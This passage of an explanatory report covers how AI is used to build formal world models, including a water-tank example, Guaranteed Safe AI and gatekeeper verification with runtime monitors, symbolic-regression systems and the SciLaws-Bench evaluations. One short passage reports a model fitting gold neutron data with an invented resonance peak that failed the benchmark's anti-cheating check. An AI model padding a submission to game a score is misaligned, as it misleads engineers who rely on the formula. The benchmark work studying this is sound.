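# AI-assisted construction of formal world models

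## Formal world models and why AI is used to write them

A formal world model explicitly describes how some part of the world changes and responds to actions, in a form that a computer can run or that supports a mathematical proof. Epidemiologists use such models to compare responses to an outbreak, and aerospace engineers use them to check a flight controller before it flies. A model can be a set of equations, a simulator, a network of causes and effects, or a program that includes randomness. For most of their history, people wrote these models by hand, but researchers now use automated search and language models for part of the work. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write equations and code as well as prose.

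In machine learning, "world model" can also refer more loosely to what a neural network has learned about its surroundings, which is stored across millions of numbers that people can't interpret directly. The assumptions of a formal model are written out, so a reader can dispute one, change it and recompute the results.

### A water tank, written three ways

Formal verification, the field that proves properties of software and machines, has a stock example in the water tank that must not overflow. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) already treats it as a classic. Take a tank with a floor area $A$ of one square metre and walls two metres high. A pump adds water at a steady rate $q$. Water leaves through a valve at the bottom, which an operator can set anywhere from shut ($u = 0$) to fully open ($u = 1$). A deeper tank drains faster, because more water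 presses on the valve, and by Torricelli's law the outflow grows with the square root of the level $h$. As a differential equation, which gives the rate of change at each moment, the tank is

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = q - u\,c\,\sqrt{h}$$

where $c$ measures how much the open valve lets through. The level $h$ is the *state*, meaning everything about the present that the model needs in order to work out the future. The rule for how the state changes is the *dynamics*. The constants $A$, $q$ and $c$ are *parameters*, and the valve setting $u$ is the action.

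Suppose that $q$ is 0.1 cubic metres a minute and $c$ is 0.1 in matching units. The level settles where inflow equals outflow, at $(q/uc)^2$, which is one metre with the valve fully open and four metres with it half open. The walls are only two metres high, so leaving the valve half open would cause a flood. Solving the equation from a starting level of one metre shows that the flood would begin after about 26 minutes, without anyone having to test this on the real valve.

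The same tank as a simulator is a short function that takes the current level and action and returns the next level:

```python
def step(h, u, dt=0.1, A=1.0, q=0.1, c=0.1):
    outflow = u * c * h ** 0.5
    return max(0.0, h + dt * (q - outflow) / A)
```

Each call to the function advances the simulation by a tenth of a minute. The function treats the outflow as constant during that time, so its results differ slightly from the equation's. It also doesn't account for the tank's rim, so it can return a level of three metres for a tank with two-metre walls. It can still be used to check whether the tank overflows, but not to calculate how much water spills.

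Real pumps pulse and real gauges are a little off. Modellers call such unexplained variation *noise*, and a probabilistic program builds it in. In simplified Python:

```python
def tank(valve, readings):
    c = sample(Uniform(0.05, 0.2))           # valve constant, unknown
    h = 1.0
    for u, y in zip(valve, readings):
        h = max(0.0, step(h, u, c=c) + sample(Normal(0, 0.002)))
        observe(Normal(h, 0.01), y)          # gauge error, about 1 cm
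```

The `sample` instruction draws a random value, and `observe` scores the whole run by how well it agrees with an actual reading. An inference algorithm weighs many such runs and returns a range of plausible values for $c$, with a probability for each part of the range. The first two versions needed a single number for $c$ from the start.

### Fitting, and what a good fit can hide

*Fitting* means choosing parameter values that bring the model's output close to the measurements. The commonest recipe minimises the sum of squared errors,

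$$\sum_t \left(h_t^{\text{model}}(c) - h_t^{\text{measured}}\right)^2$$

over possible values of $c$. A flexible enough model can score well here simply by bending itself around the noise, so careful modellers keep some observations back and use them only for testing. On these *held-out data* a model that has memorised its measurements does badly.

However, a model can match held-out data and still have the wrong parameters. Suppose an engineer modelling the tank takes $q = 0.1$ from the pump's label and fits $c$ to a week of readings, all taken with the valve fully open and the level steady at one metre. The fit gives $c = 0.1$, but the label is out of date, and the true values of $q$ and $c$ are both 0.12. The steady level depends only on the ratio $q/c$, which the engineer has right, so the model matches every reading. It also matches the following week's readings if nobody moves the valve.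 The two parameters are not *identifiable* from these data. The error shows only when someone shuts the valve and the water rises by twelve centimetres a minute instead of the predicted ten.

### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) made formal world models central to a proposal for AI safety. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can always miss the input that leads to disaster. They propose quantitative guarantees instead, built from three parts: a world model, a *specification* that states precisely which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that establishes how far the AI system meets the specification when it acts in the modelled world.

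Their formal definition starts from a policy $\pi$, a rule that turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model $m$ takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$. The system qualifies as "guaranteed safe" if the result falls in a range that people have agreed to permit. The verifier may produce a full proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows.

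Safety verification needs a world model because harm happens outside the system being verified. Without one, a verifier can only relate the system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it can show that a tank controller never keeps the valve shut for more than nine minutes, but it can't show that nine minutes is safe, because that depends on the tank.

Suppose the specification says the level must never exceed two metres. The controller may shut the valve only when the level is at or below one metre, and must fully reopen it within nine minutes. The proof is short if we assume the engineer's model. The level can rise to at most $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ metres before the valve reopens, and then it falls. The controller in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* is safe for the same reason. It chooses a new flow once per interval of length $\varepsilon$ and keeps it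 at or below $(M - x)/\varepsilon$, where $x$ is the level and $M$ the maximum, so the water cannot reach the maximum before the next decision.

The proof is valid, but the real tank overflows because its pump adds 0.12 cubic metres a minute, which brings the level to 2.08 metres after nine minutes. A proof checker would find no mistake in the arithmetic, because the false number is in the model. Researchers dispute how much trust such guarantees deserve in practice, but the guarantees depend on the model by definition. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about computer-controlled machines, noting that a safety proof covers the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

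One partial remedy is to build the uncertainty into the model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) suggests using *nondeterministic* models, which allow a range of behaviour without saying how likely each possibility is. If the tank model permits any inflow from 0.08 to 0.13, the verifier has to cover the worst case. It rejects a limit of nine minutes, since the level could reach 2.17 metres, and accepts seven. The operator has to accept this tighter limit, and the protection lasts only while the true inflow stays within the range. The world model in Dalrymple and Skalse's definition returns a set of distributions instead of just one so that it can represent this kind of uncertainty.

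Another remedy is to check the model while the machine is running. ModelPlex, a method described in the 2019 overview, generates monitors that compare the machine's observed behaviour with the safety-critical part of the model, so that a backup can take over when they disagree. However, the backup may take over too late. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) discusses a model in which the controller has already taken the unsafe action by the time a monitor could detect that an assumption about the environment has failed.

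Dalrymple and colleagues also quantify this dependence. If the model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a policy proved safe over $n$ steps should stay safe in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent if $p$ is one in a thousand and 99.9 percent if $p$ is one in a million. The guarantee therefore depends on $p$, which a proof inside the model cannot establish.

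### Why writing models by hand is the bottleneck

Engineers write adequate models by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing models by hand gives the best understanding of their assumptions and of where those assumptions stop holding, but doubt that it can work for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. The tank model has one state variable and uses a textbook law, whereas a model of a river basin or a hospital has many variables. For each link between them, someone must know the mechanism, choose a level of detail and find a number, often in a paper written for another purpose.

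A project on pharmaceutical supply chains gives some sense of the labour involved. Its team, led by the chief executive and chief technology officer of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, partly to choose applications, and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research, paid for the work through a programme whose web page, *Safeguarded AI*, is the source of this account.

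The shortage becomes more pressing as proofs get easier to produce. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, observes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Although a small program can check a very long proof, no comparable program can check that a pump performs as labelled.

Training a neural network to imitate the system removes the need to write a model by hand, but many such networks make confident, wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, and people cannot easily inspect them. Dalrymple and colleagues see more promise in language models that write probabilistic programs, because people can read the programs. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty. In every case in this report, using AI to write a model saves labour only if people can test and audit the model with less effort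 than they would have needed to write it.

### Propose, fit, test, revise

Most of the systems in the following sections run some version of the same loop. The system proposes a structure, such as a formula or a piece of code, without setting its constants. A fitting routine fills in the constants, and a test scores the resulting *candidate model*. The errors guide the next proposal.

Suppose nobody knows Torricelli's law and all the readings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 metres. A natural first model is a straight line relating outflow to water level, and fitting it gives roughly $0.05 + 0.05h$ with the valve open. Within that range the line agrees with the true outflow to about 0.15 percent, a difference too small for most gauges to detect. So the modeller tries an *intervention*, a deliberate change made to see how the system responds, and switches off the pump. The straight-line model predicts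 that the tank will empty in just under 14 minutes, but about nine centimetres of water remain at that point, and the tank actually takes 20 minutes to drain. The error is largest near the bottom, which suggests that the outflow approaches zero as the tank empties. A square root is one of the simplest curves with this property.

A physicist could have rejected the straight line without an experiment, because it predicts that water flows from an empty tank. Some systems include such checks against prior knowledge, while others use held-out data or replay recorded actions through the model and compare the results. Whether the proposals come from a search through thousands of formulas or from a language model trained on textbooks, the loop can correct only the errors that its test reveals. For example, a week of readings at a steady water level would not have ruled out the straight line.

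### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, with a budget of £59 million, set out to fund AI-assisted model-writing directly. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits it could verify against a mathematical model. Frontier AI (the most capable general systems of the day) would help domain experts build that model. The machine-learning part of the plan included extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, extracting models from scientific papers, and conjecturing models from data alone. Human teams would still have to audit the results, because every later proof would rely on those results being correct.

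In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a single £18 million award to carry out this machine-learning work, but by November it had dropped the award. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would now probably arrive "by default". Ammann, who has since succeeded him as director, writes in the May 2026 thesis that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area and moved the £18 million to tooling, meaning the languages, databases and proof checkers that AI agents would use. The first applications are in cybersecurity.

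The decision rested on a forecast about general-purpose AI, which is weak evidence of how well such systems write world models. Dalrymple cited measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI capabilities, and the chart beside his remarks tracks software research and development. That trend is relevant because a simulator is software. But a programming task usually comes with a statement of what the program should do, and nobody has such a statement for a model of an epidemic.

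Ammann's thesis keeps scientific modelling as a possible application, but with a lower standard. In fields such as climate science, epidemiology and macroeconomics, the evidence is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, and she writes that work there may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". A correct model of the tank must have the right inflow, whereas a consistent one, on the natural reading, need only avoid contradicting itself, the data and accepted laws. The engineer's model with the outdated pump label meets that standard until someone shuts the valve and the new data contradict it.

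## Symbolic regression: searching for a formula that fits the data

Symbolic regression automates the step in which the tank's modeller replaced a straight line with a square root. A program takes a table of measurements and searches for a formula that fits them, choosing both the shape of the formula and the numbers in it. Fitting only the numbers is easier, because the user has already picked the shape. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, give Kepler as an early example of someone doing the harder task by hand. He tried for four years to fit the orbit of Mars, failing about 40 times before he arrived at an ellipse.

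### Why the search is hard

Programs usually store a formula as a tree. The tree for $100\sqrt{h}$ has a multiplication at the top, with the number 100 on one branch and a square root on the other, and $h$ below the square root. A common measure of a formula's complexity is the number of nodes in its tree, which is four in this example.

A program could try every formula in order of size, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With $s$ symbols, there are $s^n$ strings of length $n$. In the compact notation that Udrescu and Tegmark use, the formula for relativistic momentum, $mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, takes 14 symbols. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about $3\times10^{16}$ strings of that length, and testing them at a million per second would take more than 900 years. A program can skip strings that aren't valid formulas, but the number of valid ones also grows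 exponentially.

The search also needs a way to choose between formulas that fit. Here are six readings of the outflow from the tank with the valve fully open, rounded to the nearest litre. The true outflow follows Torricelli's law, which is $100\sqrt{h}$ in these units, but the flow meter adds a small error.

| Depth $h$ (metres) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
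| Outflow (litres a minute) | 32 | 63 | 90 | 109 | 127 | 141 |

The next table compares six candidate formulas, each with its constants fitted by least squares. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the readings, in litres a minute. The last column gives each formula's prediction for a taller tank filled to three metres, where the true outflow is 173 litres a minute.

| Formula | Nodes | Error | Prediction at 3 m |
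|---|---|---|---|
| $94$ | 1 | 37.3 | 94 |
| $81h$ | 3 | 21.3 | 244 |
| $100\sqrt{h}$ | 4 | 0.46 | 173 |
| $37+56h$ | 5 | 6.8 | 204 |
| $0.4+99.6\sqrt{h}$ | 6 | 0.43 | 173 |
| fifth-degree polynomial | 21 | 0 | −47 |

The polynomial passes through every reading, so a search that scored formulas only by error would choose it, even though at three metres it predicts that 47 litres a minute will flow into the tank through the drain.

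Most programs therefore keep a *Pareto front*, the set of formulas that no other candidate beats on accuracy without being more complex. The straight line is removed because the square root is both simpler and more accurate. The other five stay, and someone must choose among them. A sensible choice is the formula beyond which added complexity brings little benefit. Going from $81h$ to $100\sqrt{h}$ adds one node and cuts the error by a factor of 47, whereas adding the next two nodes only fits the noise in the readings.

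Udrescu and Tegmark combine accuracy and complexity in a single score, the description length:

$$\text{description length} = \log_2(\text{rank}) + \lambda\,\log_2(\text{error}/10^{-15})$$

The rank is the formula's position in the list of all strings tried, so longer formulas add more to the total. The second term increases with the error, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. An error below $10^{-15}$ adds nothing. The algorithm selects the formula with the lowest total, provided its error is below a fixed threshold.

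### Breeding formulas

PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer, searches by *genetic programming*, which imitates natural selection. It starts with several separate populations of small random formulas. In *SR-Scientist*, Xia, Sun and Liu (2025) used PySR for comparison, with 15 populations of 33 formulas and at most 30 nodes per formula.

In each cycle, PySR draws a few formulas at random from one population and selects the fittest, based on both error and complexity. It then alters a copy. A *mutation* makes a small change to one formula, such as turning $81h$ into $81\sqrt{h}$. *Crossover* exchanges branches between two formulas. For example, the line $37+56h$ could swap its $h$ for the branch $\sqrt{h}$ from another formula, giving it the form $a+b\sqrt{h}$. The new formula replaces an older member of the population.

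After many such cycles, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and refits their constants with a numerical optimiser. Refitting matters because a formula with the correct structure can still have a large error if its constants are wrong. When the mutation turns $81h$ into $81\sqrt{h}$, the error falls only from 21.3 to 18.8, but it falls to 0.46 once the optimiser changes 81 to 100. PySR also occasionally moves good formulas between populations, and at the end it returns the best formula it found at each level of complexity.

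### Testing for structure first

Mutation and crossover change formulas at random. Udrescu and Tegmark's program, AI Feynman, first looks for properties of the data that would let it split the problem into smaller ones. It trains a neural network on the measurements to estimate the unknown function $f$ at unmeasured points.

One test is for *symmetry*. The program adds the same amount to two variables and checks whether the network's output changes. If it doesn't, $f$ depends on the two variables only through their difference, which can replace them as a single variable. Similar tests check for dependence on a sum, a product or a ratio.

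Another test is for *separability*, which means that $f$ splits into parts with no variables in common. To find out whether $f(x,y)$ is a product $g(x)\,h(y)$, the program picks a constant $a$ for $x$ and a constant $b$ for $y$, and measures how far apart the two sides of this equation are:

$$f(x,y) = \frac{f(x,b)\,f(a,y)}{f(a,b)}$$

If the function is a true product, the factors $g(a)$ and $h(b)$ cancel on the right, so the two sides are equal. Because the network only approximates the function, the program accepts a typical discrepancy of up to ten times the network's error. It then searches for $g$ and $h$ separately.

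*A framework for learning symbolic turbulence models from indirect observation data* (2025) illustrates the whole procedure with heat flowing through the wall of a pipe:

$$\frac{2\pi\kappa L(T_1-T_2)}{\ln(r_1/r_2)}$$

The flow depends on the pipe's length $L$, two temperatures and two radii, while $\kappa$ is a constant of the material. Raising both temperatures by the same amount doesn't change the flow, so their difference can replace them. Multiplying both radii by the same factor doesn't change it either, so their ratio can replace them. This leaves three variables, and the separability test splits the formula into one part that depends on the length and temperature difference and another that depends on the ratio of the radii. A polynomial fit finds the first part, and brute-force search finds the logarithm in the second.

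With these tests and a preliminary step that uses physical units to remove variables, AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a set that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. The commercial program Eureqa recovered 71. On 20 harder equations, AI Feynman recovered 90 percent and Eureqa 15 percent. An answer counted only if algebra could reduce its difference from the true formula to zero. But the data were far cleaner than most measurements, because the researchers calculated them from the formulas. For Newton's law of gravitation, AI Feynman needed a million data points and tolerated noise of only about one part in 100,000.

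### Language models as proposers

PySR and AI Feynman make no use of what the variables mean, apart from their units. An engineer who sees columns labelled "depth" and "outflow" would think of Torricelli's law before starting any search. Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, use a language model to bring in this kind of knowledge. Their prompt describes the problem and its variables and asks the model to complete a Python function, leaving the constants blank. For the tank, a proposal might look like this:

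```python
def outflow(h, params):
    return params[0] * h ** params[1]
```

A conventional optimiser then chooses the values in `params`, which would be close to 100 and 0.5 for the six readings. The optimiser handles this step because language models can produce many formulas but are unreliable at precise numerical fitting. LLM-SR discards any program that crashes or runs too long and scores the rest by their mean squared error.

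The best programs go back into the prompt as examples for the next round. LLM-SR keeps them in separate populations, as PySR does, and a new program enters its population only if it improves on the best score there. LLM-SR draws examples at random, favouring high-scoring and short programs. The randomness keeps the search from settling too early on one idea. The first example is a simple linear formula, which the language model can replace.

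Shojaee and colleagues tested the system with the language models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral on four problems they devised. It fitted the data better than conventional symbolic regression, especially outside the range of the data used for the search.

In LLM-SR, the language model proposes formulas but never examines the data itself. SR-Scientist makes the model an agent, which chooses its next steps and carries them out with software tools. One tool runs analysis code that the agent writes, for example to find where the current formula's errors are largest. The other takes a formula with unspecified constants, fits them to the data and reports the error. The agent can work for up to 25 turns before starting again from the best formulas found so far, and it can make up to 40 attempts. In Xia and colleagues' tests with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, one problem cost about 25 cents.

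SR-Scientist did much better when it could analyse the data. With GPT-OSS-120B, it produced formulas accurate to within 1 percent on 63.6 percent of a set of synthetic problems, compared with 35.7 percent without the analysis tool. Xia and colleagues excluded the worst 5 percent of each formula's predictions when measuring accuracy. LLM-SR reached 28.2 percent with the same language model, and PySR, which doesn't use a language model, reached 29.5 percent.

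But SR-Scientist found the true form of the equation on only 7 percent of these problems, and PySR on 4.7 percent. Most of SR-Scientist's accurate formulas were therefore good approximations with the wrong structure, like the straight line that described the tank well between 0.9 and 1.1 metres.

### Formulas that models already know

A language model that proposes a square root for the tank may be repeating Torricelli's law without having learned anything from the readings. Repeating a known law is useful to an engineer who wants a model of a tank, but it makes test results misleading if the aim is to measure how well a system finds laws that aren't in textbooks.

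The Feynman equations are a poor test because a language model may recall them from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues found that LLM-SR reached low errors on them in fewer than 20 rounds, and that the text of these problems was more predictable to Mixtral than the text of their new problems. Both results suggest recall. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) gives the same reason for avoiding older test sets. The concern also applies to *InsightSR* (2026), which uses a language model to narrow the search and reports 95 percent exact recovery on Feynman equations.

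Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems designed to make recall less useful. They made 111 of them by rearranging Feynman equations to solve for a different variable, such as a mass instead of the gravitational force. They dropped any rearranged problem that a language model could solve without seeing the data. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, a chemistry problem might add the unfamiliar term $kA^2/(1+\beta A^4)$, where $A$ is a concentration, to a standard reaction rate. Two experts checked that the invented equations were plausible.

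The benchmark measures *structural recovery* (finding the true form of a law) separately from numerical accuracy. GPT-4o judges structure by comparing each answer with the true equation after removing the constants from both, since simple text matching would reject equivalent formulas written differently. It agreed with human judges on 94.6 percent of 130 sampled cases. In 2025, LLM-SR running on GPT-4o-mini had the best structural score on the rearranged equations, 31.5 percent. On the synthetic problems, the best scores were 28 percent in materials science, 25 percent in biology, 11 percent in chemistry and 10 percent in physics, and no system led in all four.

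A system could score well on numerical accuracy and still score poorly on structure. LaSR, which combines PySR's search with ideas from a language model, came within 10 percent of the true values on 50.5 percent of the rearranged equations, ahead of LLM-SR's 39.6 percent, but it had the right structure on only 6.3 percent. Structure matters when a model has to work in new conditions. Among the systems that Shojaee and colleagues tested, those with higher structural scores also predicted better outside the range of their original data.

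Even the rearranged problems may not rule out recall. When Xia and colleagues tried them, the error on nearly half was very small after a single iteration, so they used only the synthetic problems for their own tests.

### Results from 2026

Numerical scores on this benchmark have since risen. *InsightSR* came within 10 percent of the true values on 80.2 percent of the rearranged equations, compared with LaSR's 50.5 percent a year earlier. On the synthetic problems it reached 92 percent in materials science but 41 percent in physics. It ran on Qwen-3.5 27B, a mid-sized open model.

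Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, trained a language model specifically for symbolic regression, using 160,000 artificial equations. The model solved 41.4 percent of the rearranged equations to within a set tolerance, against 34.2 percent for PySR. They describe this as recovering the symbolic form, but define the score by numerical error alone. Their results also show that asking a general-purpose language model for a formula is no substitute for a search. On their own test set, GPT-5.5 scored 33.6 percent this way, while PySR scored 50.6 percent.

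Comparing these percentages requires care, because they come from different problems and different ways of marking.

| System | Year | Problems | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 2025 | rearranged | right structure, judged by GPT-4o | 31.5% |
| SymbolicLM | 2026 | rearranged | numerical error within a set tolerance | 41.4% |
| InsightSR | 2026 | rearranged | numerical error within 10% | 80.2% |
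| SR-Scientist | 2025 | synthetic | numerical error within 1% | 63.6% |
| SR-Scientist | 2025 | synthetic | right structure, judged by GPT-OSS-120B, with humans deciding split votes | 7.0% |

InsightSR's 80.2 percent is strong evidence that numerical fitting has improved. But LaSR's results show that scores for numerical fit and structure can differ widely, so the 80.2 percent isn't evidence that the 31.5 percent record for structure has been beaten.

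Researchers have made progress even with very small language models. *A-SR* (2026), in which agents adapt their roles during the search, used a model with 8 billion parameters and improved on earlier numerical results in several subjects. *L2G-SR* (2026) reported the best numerical results on all five parts of the benchmark, using models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Results from models this small are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 could do in the same loop.

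Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) did measure structure in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, and they also changed the feedback that the language model receives. A single error score doesn't show which part of a formula is wrong. Their system, IGSR, therefore builds each formula as a weighted sum of terms and measures how much dropping each term would raise the error on separate validation data. It keeps the six most useful terms and gives the language model a list of the terms it kept and dropped. On the 128 synthetic problems, with every system using GPT-4o-mini, IGSR ranked ahead of LLM-SR and LaSR on both numerical accuracy and structure. Its lead on structure was small. All the systems had average ranks between 1.16 and 1.35, which implies many ties, probably because most of them failed on the same problems.

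A formula can be useful even when it isn't the true law. Saveliev and colleagues applied IGSR to data on RNA polymerase II, an enzyme that copies genes into RNA and often pauses along the way. The formula gave a negative weight to DNA methylation, a chemical marking on the gene, which suggested that methylation reduces pausing. When the team used a drug to remove methylation from human cancer cells, the enzyme paused more often and more strongly. They treat the formula as an approximation that produced a testable idea. The experiment supports that idea but doesn't show that the rest of the formula is correct.

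In their simulation of lung cancer treatment, such an approximation left out a term that matters at high radiation doses. The true equations for the tumour and the drug contain seven terms. IGSR recovered six of them almost exactly in 12 of 25 runs, and in the other 13 it replaced part of the growth law with similar-looking curves. No run found the seventh term, which makes radiotherapy kill more cells per unit of dose as the dose rises. The simulated doses never exceeded two grays, the standard unit of absorbed radiation, and in that range the term has little effect on the fit. At ten grays it would be as large as the ordinary radiotherapy term, so a formula without it would miss about half of radiotherapy's effect.

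## SciLaws-Bench: fourteen language models tested on published scientific data

Shojaee and colleagues built their 239 problems from known formulas, so they could check every answer against the true one. Real measurements don't come with a known formula. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model's formula with the best one that scientists have published for the same data. Its benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, contains 118 problems in six disciplines. It draws on 381 papers, 291 candidate laws and about eight million data points, on subjects including DNA melting, international trade and the Earth's gravity. The first results, in September 2026, covered nine language models. An October update raised the number to fourteen, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

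### Real data and hidden laws

In the first setting, SciLaws-Real, the language model receives a fixed set of measurements. It works as an agent for up to 30 turns, running Python code to explore the data and fit constants, and then submits one formula. The benchmark tests how well this formula predicts held-out data, which on some problems cover later dates or a wider range of inputs than the agent saw.

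On 52 of the problems, the formula also has to work for groups the agent never saw, with only a few constants refitted for each. If the groups were water tanks with different valves, the square-root form would have to hold for every tank, while the valve constant $c$ could vary.

In the second setting, SciLaws-Parallel, the agent starts with no data and has to run experiments on a simulator that follows an unpublished law. *NewtonBench* (2025) had already tested models on altered physical laws in simulators. Huang and colleagues tie each simulator to real measurements. They start from a published formula that fits the data with little systematic error. AI agents propose variants with a different structure, and automated checks discard any that fit poorly or break scientific constraints. A separate AI judge then picks one for its plausibility and simplicity, and the researchers fit its constants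 to the real data.

Each simulated reading is the hidden law's value plus noise drawn from the real data's errors at similar inputs. The researchers first subtract the average error in each neighbourhood of inputs, because otherwise the simulator would follow the hidden law plus a leftover trend that no agent could be expected to find. They also shrink the noise where it would drown out the law. An agent can call the simulator ten times, which on most problems lets it measure about as many different points as the real training set contains. It can repeat each measurement up to three times.

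### Three scores

The fit score, $S_N$, compares a submission's error on held-out data, $m_{\text{sub}}$, with the error of the best published formula, $m_{\text{ref}}$:

$$S_N = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_{\text{sub}}}{m_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect formula scores 1, a tie with the best published formula scores 0.5, and a formula with at least twice that formula's error scores 0, because negative results count as zero. If the best published formula for the tank had an error of two litres a minute, a new one with an error of one litre a minute would score 0.75. For problems that use $R^2$, the share of the variation that a formula explains, the same calculation applies to $1-R^2$.

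The validity score, $S_V$, is the share of checklist items that a formula satisfies. Each checklist is based on the problem's scientific background. For the tank, it might require that the outflow is never negative, rises with depth and is zero when the tank is empty. The straight line from the first section would fail the last item. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, marks the checklist and can both read the code and run the formula on chosen inputs. Every checklist also has an item against cheating, which gives a submission zero for validity if it hides a lookup table or many extra constants in its code.

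The structure score, $S_S$, applies only to the simulators and has five levels. A formula gets 0.25 if it captures only the relevant variables or the general trend, 0.5 if it recovers the published form, 0.75 if it also includes most of the added terms, and 1 if it recovers the whole hidden law, with constants of the right sign and size. GPT-5.4-mini also assigns this score, and is instructed to mark down missing terms even when the predictions are close.

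### Good fits with bad physics

For each problem, Huang and colleagues compared every pair of working submissions that differed in fit and checked whether the better-fitting formula was also more valid. The two scores agreed in 53.6 percent of the 9,279 pairs, counting each tie on validity as half an agreement, where 50 percent would mean no relationship. Ties pull the figure towards 50, and some pairs had almost identical fits. But even if half the pairs were ties, the better-fitting formula would have been more valid in only about 57 percent of the rest.

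One of the problems concerns gold, whose nuclei absorb neutrons much more readily at certain neutron energies, called resonances. A graph of absorption against energy has a peak at each resonance, including a very strong one at 4.9 electronvolts. Qwen3.7-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best fit of all fourteen models on this problem. Its score of 0.73 means its error was 54 percent of the best published formula's. However, its formula had a second peak near 47 electronvolts that doesn't appear in the data. The formula satisfied two of the five checklist items, but its validity score was zero because it failed the one against cheating.

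Physicists do sometimes find new resonances in gold. *197Au(n,γ) cross section in the resonance region* (Massimi, Domingo-Pardo and colleagues, 2010) reported a few that were missing from databases, based on measurements of neutron capture at CERN. The peak in Qwen's formula had no measurement behind it and probably improved the fit only because it added constants. Reactor operators use gold to measure the flow of neutrons, so the false peak would matter if an engineer put the formula into a simulator. The simulator would predict absorption near 47 electronvolts that the data don't support.

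A valid formula can also predict badly. In another problem, the models had to find a formula for how the proton's response to an electric probe departs from a standard curve as the probe transfers more momentum. The 37 training measurements stop at 1.83 on the momentum scale, and the test measurements run from 2.07 to 5.85. Eight of the fourteen models scored zero for fit, and seven of those eight had perfect validity scores. Many curves have a physically reasonable shape and agree with the training data, but most of the models' curves were inaccurate at higher momentum. GPT-5.4-mini did better, with a perfect validity score and a fit score of 0.44, slightly worse than the published formula with eight constants.

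### Recalled formulas and new terms

GPT-6 recovered the full hidden law on 42 percent of the problems, GPT-5.5 on 21 percent, and GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, on none. GPT-6's advantage over GPT-5.5 almost disappeared on real data. GPT-6's average structure score was 14.2 percentage points higher, but it led by only 1.2 points on fit and 1.1 on validity, and both of these smaller differences are within the margin of error. Judging the two models by their predictions alone would therefore miss most of the improvement.

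To find out how much of the performance came from memory, Huang and colleagues asked each model to write the standard formula for every problem without seeing any data. The prompt gave only the names, units, descriptions and typical ranges of the variables. Each model had five attempts, and a formula counted as recalled if at least three attempts had the same structure as the best published formula.

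Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas, 44.1 percent, and GPT-4o-mini the fewest, 15.3 percent. For 46 of the problems, none of the fourteen models could recall the formula, and for 11, all of them could. The benchmark is much less familiar to the models than the Feynman equations. GPT-6 recalled 76 percent of the Feynman equations but 33.9 percent of the formulas in SciLaws-Bench.

GPT-5.5 recalled 34.7 percent of the formulas, almost exactly as many as GPT-6, but found half as many hidden laws, so memory can't explain the difference between them. Results for the original nine models support this. They recovered the published part of the law on 85 percent of the problems with the best-known formulas and on 59 percent of those whose formulas none of them could recall, but they recovered the full law about 8 percent of the time in both groups.

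On real data, recalling a well-known formula may keep a model from finding a better one. GPT-5.5 beat the best published formula on 21 percent of the most familiar problems and on 54 percent of those whose formulas no model could recall. On one familiar problem, the strength of gravity at different latitudes, it wrote down the textbook formula and so only tied with it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because obscure formulas tend to be weaker and therefore easier to beat.

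The clearest failure came on one of the most familiar problems, the Beer–Lambert law. This law gives the amount of light a solution absorbs as $A = \varepsilon c l$, where $c$ is the concentration, $l$ is the distance the light travels through the solution and $\varepsilon$ depends on the substance. The hidden law added a term proportional to $c^p$, with an unfamiliar power $p$. All fourteen models found the textbook law, but none found the full one. Of the original nine, the weaker models left out the extra term, while the stronger ones noticed a deviation but assumed it grew with the square of the concentration. Each model could choose its own measurements, so it could have tested that assumption by comparing low and high concentrations.

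The memory test can miss formulas that a model remembers, since a model that can't name a formula from a list of variables might still recognise it after seeing the shape of the data. *SciGame* (2026), a later benchmark, addresses this more directly by including relations that scientists published after the models' training data ended.

### Choosing the wrong candidate

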